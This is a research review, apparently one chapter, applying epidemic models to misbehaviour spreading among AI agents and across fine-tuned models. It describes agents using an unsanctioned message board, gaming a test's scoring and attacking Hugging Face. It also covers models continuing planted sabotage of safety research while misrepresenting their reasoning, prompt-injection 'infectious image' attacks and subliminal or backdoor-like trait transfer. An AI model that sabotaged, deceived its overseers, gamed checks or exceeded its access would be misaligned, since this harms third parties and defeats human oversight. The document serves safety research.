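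In the run with a million agents, the team planted the image in 1,024 of them to save computing time. Almost all the agents had produced the message before round 32. By the same arithmetic, starting from a single agent would have taken about 17 more rounds, so the claim that one agent can infect a million is a modest extrapolation.

A follow-up from May 2026, Ma, Yang and Zhang's *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describes the spread with a recurrence, a formula that gives each round's infections from the previous round's. In simpler letters than theirs, it is

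pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ½ a pₜ (1 − pₜ) − g pₜ

where pₜ is the share of agents infected in round t, a is the probability that an infected questioner infects a healthy answerer, and g is the probability that an infected agent recovers during a round. Recovered agents can catch the infection again immediately, so this is an SIS model that moves in rounds instead of continuous time.

The threshold follows in one step. While infected agents are rare, 1 − pₜ is close to 1, and the infected share is multiplied in each round by

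1 + a/2 − g

The infection therefore grows only if a/2 is greater than g. An infected agent stays infected for 1/g rounds on average and infects a/2 others in each round, so R₀ = a/(2g). If a = 0.8 and g = 0.1, R₀ is 4, and infections level off at 1 − 2g/a, or 75% of agents. With a still at 0.8, raising g to 0.4 or more makes the infection die out. Ma and colleagues state that crossing the threshold leads to "widespread compromise", but whether it does depends on how far above the threshold the system is. With a = 0.5 and g = 0.2, infections would level off at only 20%.

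Agents in these simulations recover mainly when newer images push the harmful one out of the album. When Gu and colleagues cut the album from ten images to two, the share of agents producing the message in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. In some failed attempts, they also found asymptomatic carriers, agents that kept spreading the image but rarely produced the exact message. A count of misbehaving agents would have missed most of these infections.

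Ma and colleagues designed a defence that works mainly by raising g. Each agent privately rehearses conversations in several personas. If the same image and replies keep recurring, the agent looks for the image responsible and deletes it. The tests used 128 agents over 64 rounds, normally with four infected at the start. More than 95% of agents became infected at some point without the defence, compared with 5.47% in the worst result with it. That 5.47% is seven agents, three more than the usual starting number.

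The recurrence helps explain why the defence worked so well. Because a cannot exceed 1, any method that clears more than half of infected agents each round will stop the spread, however infectious the image is. In two of the settings tested, the defence recognised 96% and 92% of infected agents, but it wrongly flagged 6.7% of healthy ones.

These results show that an SIS model can describe AI agents well under the right conditions. But the experimenters programmed the agents to mix randomly, as the equations require, and they designed the image to spread, unlike an ordinary agent's mistakes.

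The choice between SIS and SIR also affects the estimate of R. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted both models to a simulated evacuation in which alarm, rather than unsafe behaviour, spread from one agent to others. The SIR model fitted worse because alarm settled at a steady level instead of dying out. Fitting SIR to that steady level drove the estimated recovery rate almost to zero, which inflated R₀ to 5.0, a figure the paper calls uninterpretable.

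### Inheriting another agent's work

An infectious image is a rather exotic danger. Agents much more often receive another agent's unfinished work, and Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, to test what they do with it. Its 20 scenarios cover tasks such as responding to security incidents, handling medical information and shutting down a model. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, one that does something forbidden and one that completes the task safely. The host is a session, and each model went through each scenario once under three conditions:

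- **Normal task:** the user asks for something legitimate.
- **Direct request:** the user asks for the forbidden action.
- **Inherited history:** the context contains the same harmful request and an earlier agent's work on it, up to the point of taking the forbidden action. The only new instruction is "Continue".

A modified model with weakened safeguards wrote the histories. Wu and colleagues scored a run as harmful only if a protected log showed that the tested model had itself carried out the forbidden action. The four models in the main comparison gave these results:

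| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Across all four models, one run in 80 was harmful on normal tasks, compared with 55 in 80 after an inherited history. The history also had an effect beyond that of the request it contained. Compared with receiving the request directly, inheriting the history changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's behaviour from safe to harmful in nine scenarios and from harmful to safe in none. Qwen's five-point rise is too small to be meaningful, since two scenarios got worse and one got better. GLM-5.3-Flash would have seemed fairly resistant if tested only with direct requests, but it did harm four times as often when it inherited the work.

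These percentages are close to the adoption probability in Wu and colleagues' epidemic model, but they are not values of R. R also depends on how many sessions an affected session passes its work to, and the experiment stopped after one step because the tested session had no other session to pass work to. We also can't tell from the normal tasks how often first cases arise, since a model that does no harm in 20 runs could still have a true rate of harm of almost 14%.

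The results also depend on what the session inherits. In a further test, Wu and colleagues cut the histories short. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history still included a complete, pending action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. They did not vary the type of ending independently of the content, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a short handover with a ready-made action may be more dangerous than a long discussion of a bad plan.

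DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm in its 60 runs with shortened histories, but it didn't complete any task safely either. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended without a resolution. A session that does nothing may still have the unsafe plan in its context, which it could pass to the next session. Counting all harmless runs as recoveries would therefore overestimate the recovery rate and underestimate R.

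Wu and colleagues separately checked whether sessions that are supposed to be isolated could contact one another. They examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found that the default settings of one, mini-SWE-agent, let two separate test environments exchange data over a shared network. Another, Harbor, blocked this kind of exchange. The researchers supplied the network address themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find the connection on its own. They also didn't test the unsafe histories over this connection.

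### Continuing misbehaviour found in the context

Other researchers have studied adoption with continuation evaluations, which place a model partway through a record of misbehaviour and check whether it carries on, or stops and reports the problem. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described tests with 297 scenarios, in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. The institute used a different model to write histories in which the agent was starting to sabotage safety research, then cut the histories off at various points.

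Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four started sabotage when the history was clean, so here too, models were more likely to continue bad behaviour than to start it.

The rates are still far below those in RogueHandoff-20. For R to exceed 1, an affected session would have to reach more than 14 others if the adoption probability were 7%, but only slightly more than one if it were 95%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and histories, so it is hard to say which of these accounts for the gap.

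The way the test presents the history may be part of the explanation. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models harmful text in their context and measured how often their later answers were misaligned. When the text was presented as an assistant's past replies, the rate was 3.9%, but it rose to 52.3% when the models were also instructed to continue in the same style. When the text was presented as documents, the instruction raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction after harmless text produced no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers were therefore common only when harmful text was combined with an instruction to continue in its style. RogueHandoff-20 also included an instruction to continue, which may have raised its rates. Real handovers often include one too, since the receiving agent's job is usually to finish what the previous one started.

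UK AISI also compared what models told users with what they wrote in their private reasoning. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview also continued the sabotage most often, so the models most likely to continue sabotage may also be the ones whose sabotage is hardest to detect from their output.

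Another difficulty is that models may realise that they did not write the history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a misaligned model could pass such a test consistently only by confessing to every planted misdeed and never to a real one, which requires it to tell the two apart reliably. This makes the test harder to cheat than most, but a good result is less reassuring if models can recognise planted histories. UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to.

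### Do new cases cause further cases?

An outbreak can occur only if agents that adopt an unsafe behaviour go on to pass it to others. Experiments that follow several steps of transmission have had mixed results.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set up teams of six agents to work on a shared coding project. One agent had instructions to hold a belief and spread it through messages. The beliefs ranged from a concern for whales to the idea that AI should dominate humans. Another agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief by the end.

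When the first agent could message everyone, a benign belief, that people should take the welfare of AI systems seriously, spread among agents running every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in their memory files. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In a second layout, the first agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass the belief to the rest of the team, and this mostly failed. Much of the spread in the first layout therefore came from one very persistent agent persuading several others, rather than from agents passing the belief along. Papadopoulos and colleagues had refined the messages for the first layout, which may have made spread in the second look harder than it is. A short warning in the agents'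 instructions made them almost completely immune, and the researchers concluded that the risk was "real but currently limited".

Behaviour can also weaken as it spreads. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a bias through seemingly unrelated text. The bias then spread to the rest of a six-agent network, weakening but not disappearing. Standard epidemic models, by contrast, treat the tenth case in a chain as just as infectious as the first. If the behaviour weakens at each step, R measured at the first step will be too high for later ones.

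It can be hard to tell whether a change in behaviour is contagion. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents became more antisocial in repeated three-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others. The paper treats this as misalignment that spreads through interaction alone, but an agent that stops cooperating after others betray it may just be protecting itself.

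Persistent memory also lets behaviour spread from one session to later ones. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a normally instructed session would carry out a goal left by an earlier, misaligned one. It did so in 58% of runs when the researchers had given the earlier session an explicit goal, and in 18% when they had described only its values.

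*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring a reproduction number. In its largest simulations, 30 people each had a personal AI assistant with a private memory, and each assistant counted as a host. The assistants could not communicate directly, but they read and wrote documents that their users shared. Three assistants began with a document containing malicious instructions. The study ran four models in each of three simulated communities, for twelve runs in total.

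Each assistant infected early in a run infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, as an epidemic model predicts. But cases grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because assistants seldom came across an infected document. Computer viruses on floppy disks spread slowly for a similar reason.

Individual assistants also varied widely around these averages. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Spread also varied by model in smaller simulations, where a chain that had reached one step had an estimated 71% chance of reaching the next with GPT-5.6 Luna, 84% with Kimi K2.6, 93% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 71%, about half of the surviving chains die out every two steps.

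In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 assistants directly and, counting those its readers went on to infect, led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting the infected assistants would not have ended this outbreak, because the document could have infected them again. A model that counts only assistants would leave out the document's role, just as a cholera model that counted only people would leave out the contaminated well. The 14 direct infections also look more like a common-source outbreak than a chain of transmission between assistants, even though an infected assistant had written the document.

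These values of R are for an attack that its designers refined until it spread. Refining it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and the designers stopped an attempt with Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. An accidental failure would not have been refined this way, so its R would probably be lower, although none of these experiments measured it.

### Spread through users and public text

The most prominent possible case of unsafe behaviour spreading between agents outside the laboratory is the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents shared a message board. Two cases from 2025 suggest that such behaviour could also spread through text that people and chatbots exchange in public, but the evidence for contagion is weak in both.

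The first case is from July 2025, when Grok called itself MechaHitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. Contagion is plausible because Grok reads posts on X, and its own replies are posts too. One session could have picked up the persona from another session's reply, or from a user who quoted it. The sessions would then be the hosts, and the public posts would carry the behaviour between them.

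A shared cause is at least as plausible as copying between sessions. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, active for about 16 hours, that made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. That change could have affected many sessions without any of them influencing another. The unusual name doesn't prove copying either. It comes from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, in which Hitler appears in a robotic suit, so Grok could have picked it up from its training data or from users' questions.

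Both explanations could be partly true. The software change may have made sessions more likely to adopt the persona, while earlier posts exposed them to it. Separating the two would require comparing sessions that had read a MechaHitler post with sessions from the same hour that had not, but outsiders don't have records of what each session read. The end of the episode does not help much, because xAI both withdrew the change and restricted Grok's replies, which together would have stopped either kind of outbreak.

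The other case involves personas that users carry from chat to chat. In 2025, Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, described people who believed that their chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had revealed a hidden self. Some of them saved prompts that brought the same persona back in a new chat, and posted the prompts online for others to try. The persona would then alternate between two kinds of host, sessions and users, because the user keeps the prompt when a session ends and can use it to start another.

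For this to grow, each user who adopts the persona must, on average, lead more than one other person to adopt it. If a posted prompt has 1,000 readers, 2% try it and 5% of those post it themselves, R is exactly 1. Nobody has good estimates of these percentages. Lopez relied largely on public posts by people who chose to write about their experiences, and these provide little information about readers who ignored the prompts or tried them once and lost interest.

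The similarity between the personas is also weaker evidence of transmission than it seems. Many of these users were talking to the same model, which could have produced similar characters in separate chats without any copying. Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues support this explanation, because their prompts kept developing the same themes, such as consciousness, persistence and "resonance", largely regardless of the belief they were meant to spread. If models tend towards these themes, thousands of similar personas could appear independently. Better evidence of transmission would be a distinctive prompt that researchers could trace from one user to the next, together with a comparison group of users who had never seen it.

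## Telling spread from a shared cause

If several AI agents all start cheating on the same afternoon, they may have learned it from one another. Or they may share model weights and a badly designed task, in which case each would have cheated on its own. Social scientists have long faced the same problem in studying people. Friends tend to be similar in body weight, smoking and drinking, but it is hard to show that they influenced one another.

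### Why connected people are alike

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two common sources of false contagion. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. In the paper's example, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both were recently injured, and their injuries then change their weight. The other is environmental confounding, which arises when friends live under the same conditions. In both cases, a change in Pat's weight helps predict a change in Lee's, but treating Pat would not help Lee.

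The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993, which he called the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who didn't understand mirrors couldn't tell from the movements alone which caused which. The same difficulty applies to an individual's behavior and the average behavior of their group, because the average is made up of individuals who may all be reacting to each other.

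A simplified version for AI agents shows why. Let d be the share of a group's tasks that are impossible and m the share of its agents that cheat. An agent's chance of cheating is

y = b m + c d

where b is the influence of the other agents' behaviour and c is the direct effect of impossible tasks. In a large group, the average chance of cheating equals the share that cheats, so y = m and

m = c d / (1 − b)

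A researcher who compares many such groups can estimate c/(1 − b), but not b and c separately. Suppose half of a group's tasks are impossible and 20% of its agents cheat. The agents may ignore each other (b = 0, c = 0.4) or influence each other strongly (b = 0.5, c = 0.2). Data on more groups of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases. But if the developer cut off all contact between agents, cheating would stay at 20% in the first case and fall to 10% in the second.

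Knowing who is connected to whom does not solve the problem either. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that homophily, contagion and the effects of people's own traits generally look alike in observational network data. To separate them, researchers must assume that they have measured the relevant traits, that influence follows a particular mathematical form, or both.

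Shalizi and Thomas used simple examples to show that a stronger statistical link in one direction between friends can't establish influence. Some researchers had taken such a link as a sign of influence, using a popular argument about one-sided friendships. They argued that if Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann, Bob should influence Ann more than she influences him, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike.

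Contagion can also look like a shared cause. In some simple models of imitation, people's choices became strongly correlated with lasting traits that had no natural connection to those choices. Something similar could happen if AI agents mostly read messages from other agents of the same version. A habit that began by chance in one version might stay there, and a developer could mistake it for a product of that version's weights.

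### Contagious height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tried the usual method on conditions that friends are unlikely to give each other. The method predicts a person's condition from a friend's, after allowing for the earlier condition of both. They applied it to surveys of between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents, each of whom had named a friend who also took part.

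Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that acne, headaches and height all appeared to spread between adolescent friends, but the effects shrank and lost statistical significance once they adjusted for the adolescents' surroundings. Before that adjustment, a friend's acne appeared to raise a person's odds of acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Each extra centimetre of a friend's height appeared to add about 0.2 centimetres to the person's own.

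The acne and headache results were weak even before that adjustment. The 95% confidence intervals for their odds ratios were 0.91 to 2.89 for acne and 0.93 to 2.33 for headaches, and both include 1, which would mean no effect. The height result was much more precise, and it is also the most informative because height can't spread between friends.

More recent methods jointly model how people choose friends and how their habits change. *The co-evolution of social networks and health-related behaviors in university students*, which followed students for two years, found contagion in six of eight habits, including smoking, exercise and video games. It found a significant tendency to choose friends with similar habits for only one, drinking sugary drinks. These results depend on the model's rules for how friendships and habits change, the kind of assumption Shalizi and Thomas had in mind.

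### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The best-documented case of possible contagion between AI agents occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

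Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the episode during six days at OpenAI and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

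The host here is a session. Using the board and joining the attack are separate behaviours, and there is much stronger evidence of contagion in joining the attack than in using the board.

### Did use of the board grow like an infection?

An agent posted the first message on the main board late in the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted. Growth from one to 53 takes 5.7 doublings, so a simple exponential fit gives a doubling time of about 31 minutes. At that pace, about 2,800 agents would have posted by the end of the sixth hour, but only 76 had.

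Perhaps the board was running out of agents to recruit. The logistic equation that described the Code Red worm passes through both counts if only about 76 agents could have joined at that stage. But so does a model without contagion, in which each agent searching for help has a fixed chance per hour of finding the board:

n = N (1 − e^(−bt))

Here n is the number of agents that have posted after t hours. With N = 94 potential users and b = 0.28 per hour, n is 53 after three hours and 76 after six. Both models have two adjustable constants, so a perfect match to two counts is weak evidence for either. At nine hours they predict 76 and 86 users, but a few agents starting or finishing could easily hide that gap.

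The first message matters even in the second model, because without it there would be no board to find. But later users do not speed up recruitment the way new infections do in an epidemic.

Later counts are even harder to interpret because the population kept changing. Many more agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. In an SIR model fitted to the number of active users, the new batches would inflate the estimated transmission rate, and the mass exit would inflate the estimated recovery rate.

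### Evidence for a shared cause

The agents on the board had unusually hard tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed had the same reason to look for help, whether or not anyone had encouraged them.

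OpenAI's technical report adds that agents could be more likely to join the board and the attack when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. The effect of extra reasoning fits both explanations, because an agent that works for longer has more time both to think of cheating by itself and to come across other agents' messages.

Training was another shared cause. An agent left the first note of this kind on 12 May, during a training run, and others soon began answering such notes. The research model behind most of the July activity was in training while that earlier board existed. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks the habit began because it also trains agents to collaborate when they have an approved tool.

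An accidental experiment supports this explanation. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that hosted the earlier board, which erased every message. Testing resumed the next day, and by 17:00 on 8 July some agents were communicating on a new board. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about that board started the main one. The erased messages could not have prompted either board, so the tendency to start one must have come from the weights or the situation, both of which remained after the deletion.

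The apparent shared cause in July may still have begun partly as transmission between agents in May and June. Agents in training found one another's notes, and training then reinforced the habit of communicating this way.

### Evidence that agents influenced one another

The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to explain without influence. When it began on 11 July, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Only about 20% of agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a promising method early that morning and another posted a working copy. More than 90% of the 533 were soon taking part, although some may have done so only briefly. If about 20% of the 533 had been taking part earlier, at least 370 joined only after that.

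The agents had the same weights and the same kinds of task before the method appeared. These shared causes can explain why so many were willing to join, but not why so many joined within hours of the news. Hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have found the same method independently on the same morning.

Dividing the 700 agents that joined by the total of 1,200 gives 58%, which is misleading because some of the 1,200 had finished before the attack began and could not have joined. The figure of over 90% is closer to an adoption probability, but it describes agents that had already chosen to stay on the board. Other agents saw the board and refused to take part.

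Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. The classifications suggest that most agents had their own reason to attack Hugging Face and that the board gave them the opportunity, but nobody checked them in detail.

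This was influence, but it did not necessarily pass through a long chain of agents. One widely read post could have recruited hundreds of them directly, as a single shared document did on a smaller scale in the simulations with personal assistants. The average number of recruits per agent for the whole outbreak would not distinguish a long chain from a single mass recruitment, because it is just under 1 in both cases if each agent after the first had one recruiter. The remedy differs, because removing one post early might stop a mass recruitment, while a chain would continue through the agents already involved.

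There is some evidence of longer chains. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. These assignments covered many cheating projects besides the attack.

A less harmful habit shows how copying and independent invention can occur in the same group. On 9 July, an agent created a "mailbox", a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and decided to follow the new convention. Wijk and colleagues could not have told copying from independent invention just by counting mailboxes, but they also had records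 of what the agents had read and how they had reasoned about it.

### When did OpenAI detect it?

OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after agents rebuilt the board and eight days after the attack began. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July.

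Some staff had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, people responding to a security alert linked the activity to ExploitGym agents using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who dealt with another security incident on 5 July did not understand the board's significance.

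A compartmental model needs a date on which these cases move from undetected to detected. Late May, 27 June and 19 July are all defensible choices. Most such models also assume that detection leads to isolation or treatment, but neither happened after the first two dates.

The delay also limited what investigators could learn about contagion. Many of the agents had stopped by 19 July, so OpenAI could no longer hide the board from some of them and see whether they behaved differently.

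### Tests that would separate the explanations

| Test | If only a shared cause is at work | If agents influence each other |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents that read a message with similar agents that did not | Both misbehave equally often | Readers misbehave more often |
| Delay the message by a random amount | Misbehaviour starts at the usual time | Misbehaviour starts later |
| Remove the channel between agents | The rate stays the same | The rate falls |

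The first test depends on good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers should keep and give to investigators on request. To apply this test, investigators would need to know what each agent read, when it read it, and what it did before and afterwards. Such tracing is feasible even in a very large incident. In a random sample of 100 messages from the OpenAI board, an AI analyst traced 93 to the exact action that posted them.

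The order of events also has to be right, because an agent can't have copied something it read later. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when most actions took place. In a check against known times, their median error was about 12 seconds. But a few estimates were much less accurate, and the worst was off by about nine hours, enough to reverse who seemed to have copied whom.

But records of affected agents are not enough. The analysis by Wijk and colleagues covered only agents that had used the board. It can show how they changed after reading a message, but not how often similar agents misbehaved without finding the board. Even records of both groups could mislead, because agents that search widely may be more likely both to find a board and to cheat.

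Assigning exposure at random avoids this problem. A developer could take 60 isolated groups of ten agents, all with the same weights and mix of tasks, and randomly split them into three sets of 20. Agents in the first set would have no channel, those in the second would have a channel with only ordinary messages, and those in the third would have a channel that also carried a message describing a forbidden but harmless shortcut. If 10%, 15% and 45% of agents then used the shortcut, the channel would account for 5 percentage points of the 45% and the message for another 30. The other 10 points would be agents who would have used the shortcut anyway.

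Randomising whole groups is important because if only half the agents in a group saw the message, they could pass it to the other half, and the difference between the halves would understate its effect. Since agents in a group influence each other, the experiment would have much less statistical power than one with 600 independent agents.

Investigators can also test their method as Cohen-Cole and Fletcher did, by applying it to something that agents don't catch from one another. The mass exit on 12 July would be a good test case. Many agents that had been exchanging messages stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. If the method finds that stopping was contagious, investigators should not trust it when it finds that cheating is contagious.

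Developers can also restart an agent many times from a point saved just before it read a message, with the message left in or taken out, and compare what it does. This test is impossible with people. Wijk and colleagues could not run it on the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

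## Do fine-tunes and successor models inherit the failure, and does a fix reach them?

AI developers rarely build a new model from nothing. They train an existing model further, or train a new one partly on text that an older model wrote, and either practice can pass a failure to the new model. This is closer to inheritance than to infection by contact. The host is a set of weights, which acquires the failure during training from a parent that the developer could in principle identify. Once training ends, the model acquires nothing more from that parent, even if the two run side by side for years.

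OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that persisted across generations of the company's models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward that accidentally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality wrote 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

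OpenAI had applied the reward only within that personality, but found that the habit had also spread to other responses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

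Anyone could have searched the training data for goblins, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data contain no visible sign of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told, for example, to love cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than such numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. In some cases, it then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

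Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passes this way only if teacher and student start from the same weights. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile even then. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in 12.9% when the test began with no instructions. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and they did not find it in the model Llama 3.1.

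Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found the transfer less fragile. Using a different model and trait, they found that the trait passed at every rank they tried from 1 to 64. It also passed when they trained all the weights, although in most of those runs it vanished later in training.

Ordinary answers can carry a trait further than number lists do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B. One was more willing than the original to risk harming people for a business objective, and the other was less willing. Both refused openly harmful requests about as often as the original, so a refusal test would not have distinguished them. Each version then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models only on the correct answers.

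One student was a model from a different company, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. In scenarios that set an objective against human safety, it avoided the harmful option 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. The teachers' own figures were 25% and 56%, so most of the difference between them transferred to an unrelated model. But when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed.

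Much of the signal lay in the roughly 2% of word positions where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10. Having a third model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the gap. A developer who checked such data for accuracy and harmful content would have found nothing wrong.

These experiments roughly indicate how strongly a trait passes on, but not how often. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) pushed teacher models towards unsafe behaviour and trained student models on the teachers' benign output. The transfer ratio reached 0.32 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. A ratio of 0.3 means that the student has a weakened form of the trait, not that three students in ten have it, as an inheritance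 probability of 0.3 would mean.

### Failures that start partway down the family

A fine-tune can also have a failure that its parent lacked. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology and assert that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It would count as a seed in the epidemic model of Wu and colleagues, and no test of the original GPT-4o could have found it.

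Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen such effects. They instructed a teacher, the small model Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

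Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the 5,000 lists don't show whether the German goes with the number task or with the name. Training ties it mainly to the task, which doesn't come up in conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so only the name is left to tie it to. The name is essential, since German answers fell to zero when they deleted the names from all the data.

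The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that passing the test was the only goal. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when that instruction was present, not much more than the 4.3% for the model without this training. When only a fifth of the data was cheating examples and the rest was honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

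Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. Nearly all of these experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data, but they still cast doubt on the common precaution of testing a suspect batch of data by training a model on it on its own. A developer could find no problem that way and then create a hidden failure by mixing the batch into a larger set. The probability that a descendant inherits a failure therefore depends on its other training data as well as on the parent.

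### The shape of real family trees

How far an inherited failure could spread depends on how many descendants models have. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One example is the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 147 members in five generations. Of the original's 18 direct descendants, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

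Many families are similarly broad and shallow, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations. Across the whole collection, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tune of it. In 40,922 of these, the parent was itself a fine-tune. So about 79% of fine-tunes came directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, and the average fine-tune had 0.21 fine-tunes of its own (40,922/191,072).

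Laufer and colleagues also studied how traits change from parent models to their fine-tunes, using the models' published descriptions rather than their behaviour. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. If traits changed at random, each fine-tune would be more like the parent than like the other fine-tune. People who fine-tune models seem to change them in the same directions, for example by dropping support for languages other than English. Two fine-tunes with the same hidden failure might therefore have got it from a popular fine-tuning data set rather than from their parent, which is the problem of shared causes again.

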